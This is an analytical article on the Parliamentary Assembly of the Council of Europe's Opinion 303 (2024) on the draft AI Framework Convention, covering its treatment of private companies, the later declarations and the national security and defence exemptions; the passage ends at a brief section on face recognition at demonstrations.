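# The Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly's Opinion 303 (2024) on the draft AI treaty

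## What the Opinion is and how it was adopted

Opinion 303 (2024) is the formal view of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe on the draft of the first international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). In the Opinion, adopted on 18 April 2024, the Assembly welcomed the draft, regretted that it did not cover companies as fully as public bodies, and proposed eleven amendments. Governments adopted the treaty, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Framework Convention), on 17 May 2024.

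### The Council of Europe and its two main bodies

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union (EU), and some of its members, such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine, are not in the EU. It works largely through its more than 200 treaties. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies.

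The Committee of Ministers takes the Council of Europe's decisions and adopts its treaties. Each member state has one vote, which its foreign minister casts. The ministers meet once a year, and between sessions the Ministers' Deputies, mostly ambassadors in Strasbourg, do the work. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) consists of members of the national parliaments. It can propose treaties but cannot adopt them. Kox (2017), in *Defending the acquis of the Council of Europe*, credited it with instigating many of the organisation's treaties.

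### Why the ministers consult the Assembly

The organisation's founding Statute gives the Assembly no vote on treaties. Article 23.a allows the Committee of Ministers to ask for the Assembly's opinion on a draft but does not require it to. In the Council of Europe's *Resolutions (51) 28-30 B* (1951), the Committee undertook to consult the Assembly before inviting a new state to join. The same document includes rules on conventions, adopted the same day, that do not require consultation with the Assembly.

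The Assembly spent decades asking for a say in draft conventions. Its 1973 recommendation explained that a national parliament can approve or reject a convention but cannot amend it, so parliamentarians who want different wording have to be heard before governments settle the text. Twenty-five years later, the Assembly's *Modification of the procedure for adoption of Council of Europe conventions* (1998) reported that the ministers still consulted it only case by case, and often only after it asked. It requested systematic consultation, a joint working group for cases of disagreement, and "co-decision", meaning a share in the power to adopt treaties.

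Kox reported that the Committee of Ministers has consulted the Assembly on every draft treaty since 1998. PACE said in its news release on Opinion 303 that the Assembly "must give its opinion" before adoption, but this requirement rests on that practice, not on the wording of the Statute. The ministers still adopt treaties alone, and they wait for the Assembly's opinion but may disregard it. An opinion to the Committee needs a larger majority in the Assembly than an ordinary vote does. The threshold is two-thirds, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by a European network of parliamentary technology-assessment offices.

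### The treaty, and what the Assembly had wanted from it

The Framework Convention obliges each Party (a state, or the EU, that has agreed to be bound) to keep activities throughout the lifecycle of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains general principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Parties must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and must assess and reduce the risks such systems pose. They report to a Conference of the Parties, which follows up on the treaty's implementation. The explanatory report, the commentary published with the treaty, describes the aim as helping Parties carry out their existing human rights obligations when AI is involved, not creating new human rights.

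The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), an intergovernmental body, negotiated the text in ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024, according to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* by the Assembly's rapporteur, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir (2024). The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Israel, Australia and several Latin American countries took part alongside the member states. Their participation gave the treaty its claim to global reach, but also meant that the text had to suit states with very different legal systems.

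The Assembly had already called for an AI treaty in October 2020, while a preparatory committee known as CAHAI was still studying whether one was feasible. That month it adopted resolutions and recommendations from seven committee reports, on subjects from policing and health care to self-driving cars and brain-computer interfaces. It asked the Committee of Ministers for a binding instrument, possibly a convention open to non-European states, that would cover the whole lifecycle of AI systems, address "all stakeholders" and include a means of enforcement. The instrument was to be based on five principles: transparency, fairness, human responsibility for decisions, safety, and privacy.

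The Assembly wanted the instrument to limit the use of AI by both states and private actors to control people, and to guard against the concentration of data and power in a few large firms. It said that principles companies adopt for themselves were "not adequate and sufficient tools to regulate AI". Some of its narrower requests from 2020 are also relevant to the Opinion. It had asked for effective judicial review of AI in policing, and for trained health professionals always to validate decisions involving AI in medicine.

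### Four weeks for an opinion

The CAI delivered its finished draft (the March 2024 draft) on 15 March. On 20 March the Committee of Ministers sent it to the Assembly and asked for an opinion as soon as possible. The ministers had already set 17 May as the date for adopting the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's notice of the transmission, *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence*.

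To meet that date, the Assembly had to use its April session and an urgent procedure. Its Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights had appointed Ævarsdóttir on 4 March, before the draft was final, and issued her report on 16 April. The full Assembly debated it two days later and voted unanimously, with 66 in favour and no abstentions according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The members approved their own Opinion on the draft convention, although Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* described the vote as approval of the draft itself.

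Ævarsdóttir had chaired the Assembly's sub-committee on AI, attended several CAI plenary meetings and submitted drafting proposals, but she could not attend the drafting group, which admitted only potential Parties. She wrote that this group settled the final compromises on the treaty's scope at the very last stage and left the plenary no time for meaningful debate. Her account is not neutral, because she had lost the argument over scope. But Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had also pushed for a stronger text, likewise complained in public that the process had moved away from the open, multi-stakeholder model first envisaged. The organisation's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, took the opposite view. She told the ministers on 17 May that the involvement of experts, companies and civil society had produced a "strong, balanced" treaty.

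### The critics

Ævarsdóttir gave a full chapter of her report to criticisms of the draft. The main ones came from five quarters.

| Critic | Date (2024) | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society groups, academics and experts, in an open letter | March | Equal coverage of the public and private sectors; no blanket exemptions for national security and defence |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority | 11 March | A scope wider than public authorities and those acting for them; "red lines" that prohibit unacceptable uses; less general provisions |
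| Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights | 13 March | Protection against violations by public and private actors; exemptions only where lawful, necessary and proportionate; criteria for bans; a right to human review of automated decisions |
| European Network of National Human Rights Institutions | 14 March | Equal coverage of both sectors; national security uses inside the treaty; criteria for bans; independent oversight; firmer wording |
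| Amnesty International | 11 April | Bans on practices such as public facial recognition and predictive policing; coverage of all actors; no blanket exemptions for security, defence or research; redress for people affected |

All five wanted the treaty to cover private companies. The signatories of the open letter warned that leaving companies out would give them "a blank check". In a related letter to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, the writers argued that if the United States feared a conflict with its own law, it should take an exception for itself and not ask every other country to give up safeguards.

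The open letter and the statements by the Data Protection Supervisor and the Commissioner came while governments were still negotiating the March 2024 draft. The Supervisor objected to a treaty limited to public authorities and bodies acting for them, but the final compromise also requires every Party to address the risks from other private actors, though each may choose how. The network of human rights institutions spoke at the close of the last CAI plenary, and Amnesty wrote to Ævarsdóttir four weeks later, so their objections count more heavily against the text the Assembly reviewed.

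Ævarsdóttir agreed with most of the critics about scope, but she proposed only amendments she considered important and compatible with the structure of the agreed draft. Her proposals on national security, bans, human review and the environment all responded to critics' requests. She did not propose Amnesty's list of forbidden practices or any change to the research exemption. Nor did she try to replace "seek to ensure" with "ensure", as the Conference of INGOs, the Council of Europe's body for international non-governmental organisations, had asked, although she accepted that such soft phrases could make the treaty harder to enforce.

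### What the Assembly adopted

The Opinion, published as PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), has twelve paragraphs. The Assembly adopted the committee's draft with minor changes to the wording.

The Opinion begins by welcoming the draft treaty. The Assembly accepted the draft's "very general and abstract provisions" as a consequence of bringing diverse legal traditions into one treaty, and was satisfied that it included most of the Assembly's 2020 principles. But the Assembly thought the draft could have presented privacy and equality as individual rights and not only as principles, and could have been clearer about governments' duty to tell citizens when they use AI in procedures that lead to binding decisions. It also thought the drafters had missed a chance to cover the good that AI might do for democracy.

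The Assembly next regretted that the draft lets each Party declare for itself how it will deal with companies, a differentiated approach it described as "a significant loophole". It proposed no amendment on this point, but called on member states to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies in full when they ratify. It then proposed eleven amendments: two to narrow the exemptions for national security and defence, and nine on other matters, from elections to whistleblowers. In the closing paragraphs, the Assembly asked to take part in the Conference of the Parties and gave its own sub-committee the job of promoting ratification.

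The Assembly addressed its main complaint to the governments that would later ratify the treaty. Only its proposed amendments depended on what the ministers did before 17 May.

### Twelve days, and no reasoned reply

Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* records that the Ministers' Deputies approved the draft on 30 April, twelve days after the Assembly's vote. The Deputies had little room to make substantive changes in that time. The CAI had finished its negotiations in March. The United States, Canada, Japan and the other non-members had helped negotiate the draft but have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, so the Deputies would have had to either go back to them or change it without them. Ævarsdóttir had already judged it "rather unrealistic" to expect governments to reopen talks on the private sector.

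Small changes to the treaty's wording were still possible, as were changes to the explanatory report, which is not binding. Ævarsdóttir had prepared for this by offering an addition to the explanatory report as an alternative to amending the treaty on judicial review and the powers of national oversight bodies. The Deputies had a revised document before them on 30 April. In its title, "artificial intelligence, human rights" from the March 2024 draft had become "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights", a change the Assembly had not requested.

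According to the annotated agenda, the Council of Europe's *133rd Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2024), the Deputies "took note with appreciation" of Opinion 303 when they approved the treaty text. That clause is the whole official response. It is a courtesy and does not commit the ministers to anything on the eleven amendments. The ministers' decision of 17 May does not mention the Opinion. In it, they adopted the treaty, took note of the explanatory report and agreed to open the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe's document list for the session includes the treaty and the explanatory report under this item, but no reply to the Assembly. No reasoned answer to the amendments appears to be public.

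The ministers also adopted the treaty without debating it. The Council of Europe's *Minutes of the sitting held at the Palais de l'Europe, Strasbourg* (2024) record that, before the speeches, the chair asked for comments on the agenda, saw none, and declared the agenda and the attached decisions adopted together. Theodoros Rousopoulos, the Assembly's President, had named AI as one of his priorities when he took office that January. In his speech, he spoke mostly about Ukraine and gave AI a single clause, saying it "must be used as an instrument and not as a weapon". He did not mention Opinion 303, but he did remind the ministers that the Assembly had supported Kosovo's membership in the same month it adopted the Opinion.

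## Private companies: a call to governments instead of an amendment

The Assembly's main complaint was about Article 3.1, which sets how far the treaty applies to companies. In her report, published by the Assembly, Ævarsdóttir called the treaty's scope the most disputed issue in the negotiation. Yet the Assembly proposed no amendment to Article 3.1 in its Opinion and relied instead on the declarations that governments submit when they ratify the treaty.

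### What Article 3.1 requires

The treaty covers only AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3.1 divides these by who carries them out. Under Article 3.1.a, each Party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report defines both terms broadly. Public authorities range from municipalities to supranational bodies, and include private persons who exercise official powers. Private actors working on their behalf include companies that work under a government contract or provide public services.

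Article 3.1.b covers all other private actors. Each Party must "address risks and impacts" from their use and development of AI in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do so by applying Chapters II to VI of the treaty to these actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

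If a city hires a software firm to screen welfare applications with AI, Article 3.1.a applies, and the applicants are entitled to whatever protection the treaty requires. If the firm sells a similar system to a private employer for screening job candidates, Article 3.1.b applies, and the candidates' protection depends on what their government has declared.

That choice matters a great deal because Chapters II to VI contain nearly all of the treaty's substantive duties. A government that applies them to companies must, for example, give people an effective way to complain when an AI system violates their rights, and enough information to contest the decision. It must also have measures to identify and reduce the risks of companies' systems, and must seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. A government that opts for "other appropriate measures" has only the general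 duty to address the risks from the private sector.

According to the explanatory report, a Party must adopt or keep measures of some kind to meet that general duty, and merely acknowledging the risks is not enough. The measures may be administrative or voluntary, and need not include new legislation. A government could therefore try to rely on a voluntary code of conduct for companies, the kind of instrument the Assembly had rejected as inadequate in 2020.

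Full application is also less strict than it sounds. The treaty binds states and imposes no duties directly on companies. For every part of the treaty, the explanatory report allows governments to use non-binding guidance and industry agreements alongside or instead of legislation. In practice, a Party applying Chapters II to VI must address each subject in them, from remedies to discrimination, while a Party taking other measures can choose which subjects to address.

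### How full coverage became a choice

Ævarsdóttir's report describes the compromise in three stages. The draft published in December 2023 offered several options for the scope. Ævarsdóttir backed Option A, which did not exclude private actors, because it matched both the Assembly's resolutions and the position of CAHAI, the preparatory committee. Some negotiating states would not accept equal coverage of public and private actors, so the draft also included Options B and C, which treated the private sector differently. These would have obliged all Parties either to take appropriate steps to achieve the treaty's aims among private entities or to address the risks from them progressively.

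Before the final plenary in March 2024, the negotiators received a version with a new kind of option, under which the treaty would have applied to companies unless a state declared that it was opting out. One proposal set strict conditions for opting out and still required states that did so to take appropriate steps against the risks from private actors. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A but would have accepted this proposal. She expected only a minority of states to opt out, so full coverage would have remained the rule.

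The drafting group then settled on the present text, which Ævarsdóttir called an "à la carte" system. It keeps much of the conditional opt-out, including a declaration and a minimum duty for everyone, but drops the default, under which a government that said nothing would have had to apply the treaty to companies in full. Full application is now one of two options of equal standing, and it applies only if a government chooses it. She did not explain why the group rejected the opt-out. One plausible reason is that it would have marked the states using it as exceptions.

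### The Assembly's objections

In the Opinion, PACE objected first that the system is "far from ideal for legal certainty". Anyone who wants to know what the treaty requires of companies in a given country has to check that country's declaration, which the government can later change. The drafters expected Parties that began with other measures to develop their approach over time, but nothing in Article 3.1.b prevents a Party from amending its declaration to commit to less, even if it had declared full application.

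The Assembly saw a loophole in this approach because private companies develop and use many AI systems. At the end of the negotiations, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions had written of "an important protection gap", and this passage of the opinion closely follows its statement.

The Assembly's most strictly legal objection was that the approach conflicted with states' positive obligations. Human rights treaties bind states rather than companies, but a state can breach them by failing to act. If a company's hiring software systematically rejected women and the law gave them no protection, the state might be responsible even though no official was involved. To support this principle, the Assembly cited judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and recommendations by the Committee of Ministers itself.

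The objection is sound in principle, but it does not show that Article 3.1.b permits what human rights law forbids. The provision's last sentence bars a Party from using it to derogate from, or limit, its international human rights obligations, and Article 21 separately protects existing rights. A Council of Europe member that chooses "other appropriate measures" therefore keeps all its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. However, people lose a common list of what those obligations mean for AI, and may have to establish their meaning in court, case by case.

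The point is also weaker outside Europe. Of the Assembly's three authorities, the Guiding Principles and the recommendations are not binding, and the Court's case law interprets obligations that bind only the Council of Europe's members. For countries such as the United States or Japan, the treaty could have added more to existing duties towards people harmed by companies, and the flexible wording matters most for these countries.

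### Why the Assembly proposed no amendment

Ævarsdóttir did not expect governments to reopen a compromise they had struggled to reach. She took a harder line on national security and proposed new wording there. The private sector problem is different because each state can fix it on its own, by applying the treaty to companies in full, without amending Article 3.1.

The Assembly therefore called on all member states of the Council of Europe to declare, when ratifying, that Chapters II to VI apply fully to private actors. Ævarsdóttir wrote that she expected every member state that ratified to make this declaration. She thought consistency required it because the Committee of Ministers had originally asked for a "transversal" treaty, one that cuts across sectors, and had adopted a recommendation on business and human rights in 2016.

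The Assembly did not make the same direct request to states outside the Council of Europe. It accepted that some of them might not apply the treaty's obligations to companies, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would lead them to do so over time.

There is a reasonable case for the compromise. A treaty doesn't protect people in countries that don't join it, and Ævarsdóttir herself considered global reach one of this treaty's main merits. Insisting on equal coverage might have kept out states that are home to many large AI developers. The compromise also gives every Party at least some duty towards people affected by private AI and requires each to state its choice publicly. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova, likewise relates the treaty's treatment of public authorities and private actors to the context in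 which states negotiated it.

But the need for global reach explains only why some states had to be allowed to avoid full coverage of private companies, not why all of them did. The conditional opt-out would have accommodated the reluctant governments while holding the rest to full coverage, which is the strongest argument against the adopted text.

### What changed before adoption

The text on private companies changed very little between March and May 2024. The March draft, which PACE published with the ministers' request for an opinion, already contained the two routes, the right to amend a declaration and the sentence barring derogation from international obligations, so that sentence was not a concession to the Assembly. Article 3.1.b of the final treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) has only editorial changes, such as "this Convention" in place of "the Framework Convention". The explanatory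 report's passages on private actors are also nearly identical in the two versions.

The adopted version adds declarations under Article 3.1.b to the events of which the Council of Europe's Secretary General must notify states under Article 36. The Assembly had not asked for this addition, which makes the declarations slightly more prominent but hardly changes the law. The March draft already required notification of "any other act, declaration, notification or communication" concerning the treaty, and its explanatory report said that the Secretary General would share the declarations immediately.

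### Reporting as compensation

The negotiators had added the reporting duty in Article 24 as part of the same compromise, and Ævarsdóttir saw it as compensation for the unequal treatment of the public and private sectors. Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a Party, and "periodically thereafter", on what it has done under Articles 3.1.a and 3.1.b. A government that chooses "other appropriate measures" therefore has to tell the other Parties what those measures are.

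How useful this is depends on what the Conference does with the reports. The treaty does not expressly empower it to monitor compliance, though Ævarsdóttir would have preferred that it did. She thought the Conference could still carry out reviews, because Article 23 allows it to identify problems and make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. Article 23 also mentions the effects of "any declaration made under this Convention" as a subject for discussion, which supports her reading because it lets the Conference discuss the declarations on private actors directly.

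However, the Conference's recommendations are not binding, and its members represent the governments whose conduct it would review. It must also adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, and under Article 24 those rules govern the format and process for reports. A single Party could therefore block a demanding reporting format. The treaty sets no interval for reports after the first one. It thus allows the "proper review" that the Assembly asked for, but the Parties would have to agree to it.

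### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

None of these procedures has started, because the treaty is not yet in force. Five signatories must first ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Three months must then pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. In October 2026, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a status page kept by the Dutch government, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so four more ratifications were needed, at least three of them by member states.

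Even if all four had followed that same month, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027. The first reports therefore cannot be due before February 2029, almost five years after the Assembly placed its hopes in reporting and peer pressure.

The treaty has more signatures than ratifications. Its signatories include the EU and 15 member states of the Council of Europe, the most recent of which, Albania, signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye are the only member states outside the EU that have not signed. The other five signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The negotiators kept the text flexible for the sake of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations, but fewer than half of those states have signed it and none has ratified it.

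The EU took 20 months to ratify the treaty after signing it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's member governments gave final approval on 21 April in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May in Chișinău, during the annual session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026).

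### The three declarations

Only three signatories have published a declaration under Article 3.1.b.

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice for private actors | Means it names | Ratified by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Full application of Chapters II to VI | None | No |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | "Other appropriate measures" | None | No |
| EU | 15 May 2026 | Application of Chapters II to VI to private actors that market, make available or use AI systems in the EU | The EU's AI Act; other EU law "may also apply" | Yes |

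Norway's declaration comes closest to what the Assembly requested. It is one sentence long and does not limit the kinds of activity or the means of implementation.

The EU's declaration matters most, because it stands in for those of 27 governments. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argues that the treaty overlaps so much with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that only the EU has the power to conclude it. The Assembly addressed its call to "all member States", but 27 of the 46 therefore do not ratify the treaty separately or submit declarations of their own. Their national parliaments have no ratification to approve, so the Assembly's members from those countries lose the chance to press for full application there.

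In its declaration, the EU promises to apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors, as the Assembly would have wished. But the declaration refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, while the treaty covers a system's whole lifecycle, from design to retirement. In practice, EU law regulates the design of many systems before they can be sold. Still, a company that develops a system in the EU only for customers elsewhere seems to fall outside the declaration's wording.

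The more important qualification is that the EU will apply the chapters "through the implementation of" the AI Act. That law was already in force when the Commission made its proposal, so the declaration adds no new duties for companies. The AI Act also does not cover everything in the treaty. The Commission wrote that it covers the treaty's principles and obligations "to a large extent" and pointed to other EU laws on data protection, discrimination, online platforms and product liability. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others in detail as high-risk, but private uses outside these categories carry far fewer duties. Whether people affected by those uses get everything Chapters II to VI promise depends on the other laws, and the declaration commits the EU to them only weakly, stating that they "may also apply".

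The declaration the EU submitted is almost word for word the text that the Council of the EU published with the proposal a year earlier, in June 2025. Neither the Parliament's consent nor the governments' approval led to a stronger commitment. The EU has formally met the Assembly's request by declaring its existing law sufficient. That law sets binding rules for companies that are much more detailed than the treaty's, but the declaration alone would not clearly prevent the EU from weakening the AI Act later.

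EU member states could still make separate declarations. The Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the other Parties refuse, it plans to propose that the member states join alongside the EU. The rules of procedure require consensus, so any Party could block the 27 votes and prompt that proposal.

Ukraine is the only signatory to have chosen "other appropriate measures". It is not yet a Party and may still change its declaration, but as a member of the Council of Europe it is one of the states to which the Assembly appealed. Its declaration repeats the treaty's formula without naming a law, authority or programme. Article 3.1.b requires a Party to specify "how it intends to implement" its obligation, for the sake of legal certainty and transparency, according to the explanatory report. Ukraine's declaration leaves unclear what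 a company there must do and what someone harmed by the company's AI system can expect, which is the uncertainty the Assembly had predicted.

The other 18 signatories have made no declaration, and the treaty does not require one until they ratify. They include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, all five signatories from outside the Council of Europe, and Iceland, Ævarsdóttir's country.

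## National security and defence: the amendments that were not taken up

The Assembly settled for an appeal to governments on companies, but it tried to change the treaty itself on security. In her report for the Assembly, Ævarsdóttir wrote that she could not "accept a full exemption of national security". The first two of the eleven amendments would have rewritten the treaty's terms on security and defence, but the ministers adopted neither.

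### Exemption or restriction

Under Article 3.2 of the March 2024 draft, which PACE published with the ministers' request, a Party need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The article adds an "understanding" that such activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes. Article 3.4 excludes national defence from the treaty unconditionally.

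Amendment 9.1 in the Opinion that PACE adopted would have replaced Article 3.2 with a single rule covering both national security and defence. A Party could have restricted the treaty's provisions if its AI activities were necessary to protect national security or defence, complied with international law and respected democratic institutions. Amendment 9.2 would have deleted Article 3.4, because that article excluded defence from the treaty altogether and would have contradicted the new rule.

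Under the draft, a government has no duties under the treaty towards people affected by activities related to national security. The amendment would have applied the treaty to security services and armed forces by default, and a government would have needed grounds for restricting it. Those grounds were narrower than the draft's exemption, since much that relates to national security is not necessary to protect it. For example, an intelligence agency that uses AI to sort job applications could argue that recruitment is related to national security, but it would struggle to show that the software is necessary to protect national security.

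The amendment also made respect for international law a condition, introduced by "if". A government whose security service violated human rights would have lost its right to restrict the treaty. The draft's phrase "with the understanding that" may also set a condition, or it may only record what the negotiators assumed. On the second reading, an unlawful operation breaches other treaties but stays outside this one.

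The Assembly's wording had its own weakness, since it required the AI activity, but not the restriction, to be necessary. A government that needed face recognition to find an armed suspect could have claimed the right to set aside any provision of the treaty, including those it could easily have respected. The amendment did not mention proportionality either. Ævarsdóttir suggested explaining the full human rights test in the non-binding explanatory report.

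### Where the wording came from

The negotiators' draft of December 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023) contained several options on national security. Option A was an exemption, and A2 was a close variant. Option B would have protected a Party's ability to take whatever measures "it determines are necessary", leaving the judgement to that Party's government. Option C allowed only restrictions, and Ævarsdóttir based her amendment partly on it.

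| | Option A | Option C | Article 3.2 (March draft and adopted treaty) | Amendment 9.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a Party may do | Not apply the treaty | Restrict its provisions | Not apply the treaty | Restrict its provisions |
| Interests | Essential national security | Essential national security | National security | National security and defence |
| Link to those interests | "to protect" | "necessary to protect" | "related to the protection of" | "necessary to protect" |
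| Compliance with international law | Condition | Condition | "Understanding" | Condition |
| Respect for democratic institutions | Condition | Not mentioned | "Understanding" | Condition |

The final text is closest to Option A but looser. Between December and March the negotiators dropped "essential", loosened the link to security and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". Some states had been pushing for a blanket exemption, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (2024). Ævarsdóttir strengthened Option C by adding the reference to democratic institutions, but she too removed "essential", which widened the range of interests a government could invoke. She did not explain the removal, which brought her text closer to the March draft and may have been a concession.

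The Conference of INGOs (CINGO) had argued for a similar rule before Option C appeared. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) offered the negotiators two solutions. They could leave national security out of the text, so that national courts would continue to weigh it against human rights, or mention it only as a ground for restricting rights, where the restriction is prescribed by law and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. According to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented the Conference in the negotiations, seven other organisations endorsed the position, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials.

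In its 2024 submission to the Assembly, the Conference again asked for restrictions subject to legality, necessity and proportionality. Ævarsdóttir wrote that she had drawn her amendments from stakeholders' proposals and her own earlier drafting suggestions. The amendment uses the structure the Conference had asked for but names only one of the three tests, necessity.

### The rapporteur's argument

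Ævarsdóttir mainly argued that security services already work under human rights law. When a government invokes national security to justify an AI tool that interferes with someone's rights, the interference must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary in a democratic society and proportionate. Proportionate means that the harm to the person may not outweigh what the measure achieves. National security is a legitimate aim, so governments usually meet that requirement easily, and disputes are normally about the others.

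She gave two further examples of treaties that include national security in their scope. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, covers personal data processed for national security but allows exceptions. It also deals with security and defence in the same article, as she proposed to do. For states outside Europe, she cited the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which permits restrictions on security grounds but contains no general exemption. Convention 108+ is the better precedent because it comes from the same organisation and concerns a closely related technology.

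Ævarsdóttir distinguished the treaty from the EU's AI Act, which had just excluded national security. She said the EU had to exclude it because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states, whereas the Council of Europe's powers have no such limit. She also doubted that governments could separate security from policing in practice, and pointed to recent cases in which authorities had used spyware against selected people.

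On defence, she noted that the European Court of Human Rights has reviewed military operations, including some abroad. She cited reports that the Israeli military was using AI to identify targets in Gaza, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called deeply troubling earlier that month. Finally, she objected that the security exemption, unlike the compromise on companies, carries no duty to report under Article 24.

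The objection about reporting is correct, but the amendments would have only partly solved the problem. Bringing national security into the treaty would have required governments to cover it in their periodic reports, but neither amendment required them to disclose which provisions they had restricted or why.

### The case for the exemption

For defence, the drafters relied on Article 1.d of the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes matters relating to national defence from the organisation's scope. They copied this wording into Article 3.4 of the treaty. The argument has some force against the amendment, because applying the treaty to armed forces would have required governments to assess the risks of military AI and subject it to oversight, and a government could reasonably call that regulating defence. The Assembly itself had said in 2023 that the right forum for rules on autonomous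 weapons was a UN body, the meeting of states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

But the Statute has never stopped the European Convention on Human Rights from applying to soldiers. Babická and Giacomin pointed out in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (November 2024) that the human rights convention even has an article on what states may do in wartime. The Statute therefore explains why governments were cautious about defence, but it does not show that they had to exclude it completely. It also does not support the exemption in Article 3.2 of the AI treaty, because Article 1.d of the Statute does not mention national security.

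The case for exempting national security is mainly political. Governments regard security as their own business, and many share intelligence with one another on the condition that it stays secret. Some might have stayed out of a treaty that made them justify each departure from its rules. *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, a 2024 commentary from the Global Governance Institute, describes this as a familiar trade-off in human rights treaties, where stricter terms tend to mean fewer ratifications. Article 34 sharpened the trade-off by permitting no reservations except one for federal states. If amendment 9.1 had been adopted, a government that objected to it could not have joined the treaty and opted out of the amendment.

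This answers Ævarsdóttir's proposal but does not address the principle behind it. She had already accepted that a compromise on companies could be worth making for wider membership, and her only reason for treating security differently was that an exemption was wrong in law. But governments have not yet delivered the membership that the compromise was supposed to secure.

The strongest legal defence of Article 3.2 is that it takes no rights away. Security activities must still comply with human rights law, and under Article 21 nothing in the treaty limits existing rights and obligations. Ævarsdóttir went too far when she called the exemption "contrary to existing human rights obligations", because a state doesn't violate one treaty by leaving a subject out of another.

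Yet the same reasoning would make most of the treaty unnecessary. In every field, the treaty only helps governments put existing rights into practice, through duties such as risk assessment, documentation and complaint procedures. Under Article 3.2, people lose the protection of those duties. The Conference of INGOs argued to the Assembly that if the treaty only adapts existing rights to AI, there is no reason to withhold that adaptation from security alone.

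The Conference had also warned in 2023 that existing law would protect people unequally, because the European Convention does not bind states outside Europe. As with companies, the gap is therefore wider for residents of those states, who have to rely on protections such as national constitutions and the UN covenant.

### What the ministers adopted

Article 3.2 of the final treaty, published by the Council of Europe (2024), differs from the March draft only by the deletion of one "the". Article 3.4 is unchanged.

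The explanatory report narrows the security exemption somewhat. The exemption applies to both public and private bodies, but "only if and insofar" as their activities relate to protecting national security. If a system is "dual use", meaning it serves both security and other purposes, the treaty still covers its other uses. A government cannot exempt every use of a translation program just because its intelligence service also uses it.

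Ordinary law enforcement also stays within the treaty's scope. The explanatory report lists the prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of crimes, including threats to public security. But this holds only as long as national security interests "are not at stake", and the drafters did not define those interests or name anyone to decide when the exception applies. In a terrorism investigation, police and security services often pursue the same people with the same tools. The government can then call the work law enforcement or national security, whichever suits it, at least until a national court or oversight body objects. The explanatory report does not clear up this blurred line, which worried Ævarsdóttir.

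On defence, the explanatory report adds only that international law still covers military AI. It does not discuss systems with both military and civilian uses. If the police later adopt a surveillance system that an army developed, the treaty presumably covers their use of it but not the army's design and testing.

The clarification that Ævarsdóttir suggested added nothing to the explanatory report, because most of it was already there. The version that the Assembly received in March stated that security activities interfering with human rights must be "provided for by law" and be necessary and proportionate, and the Council of Europe's final version repeats the sentence unchanged. The suggestion makes more sense alongside her own amendment, under which this test would have governed when a Party could restrict the AI treaty. In the adopted version, the test only describes what other treaties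 require. A government that fails it violates those treaties, but the passage does not bring the government's activity back under the AI treaty.

### Face recognition at a demonstration

Neither wording would ban a security service from using cameras and face recognition to compare everyone at a demonstration with a list of suspects. Amnesty International had wanted such a ban.

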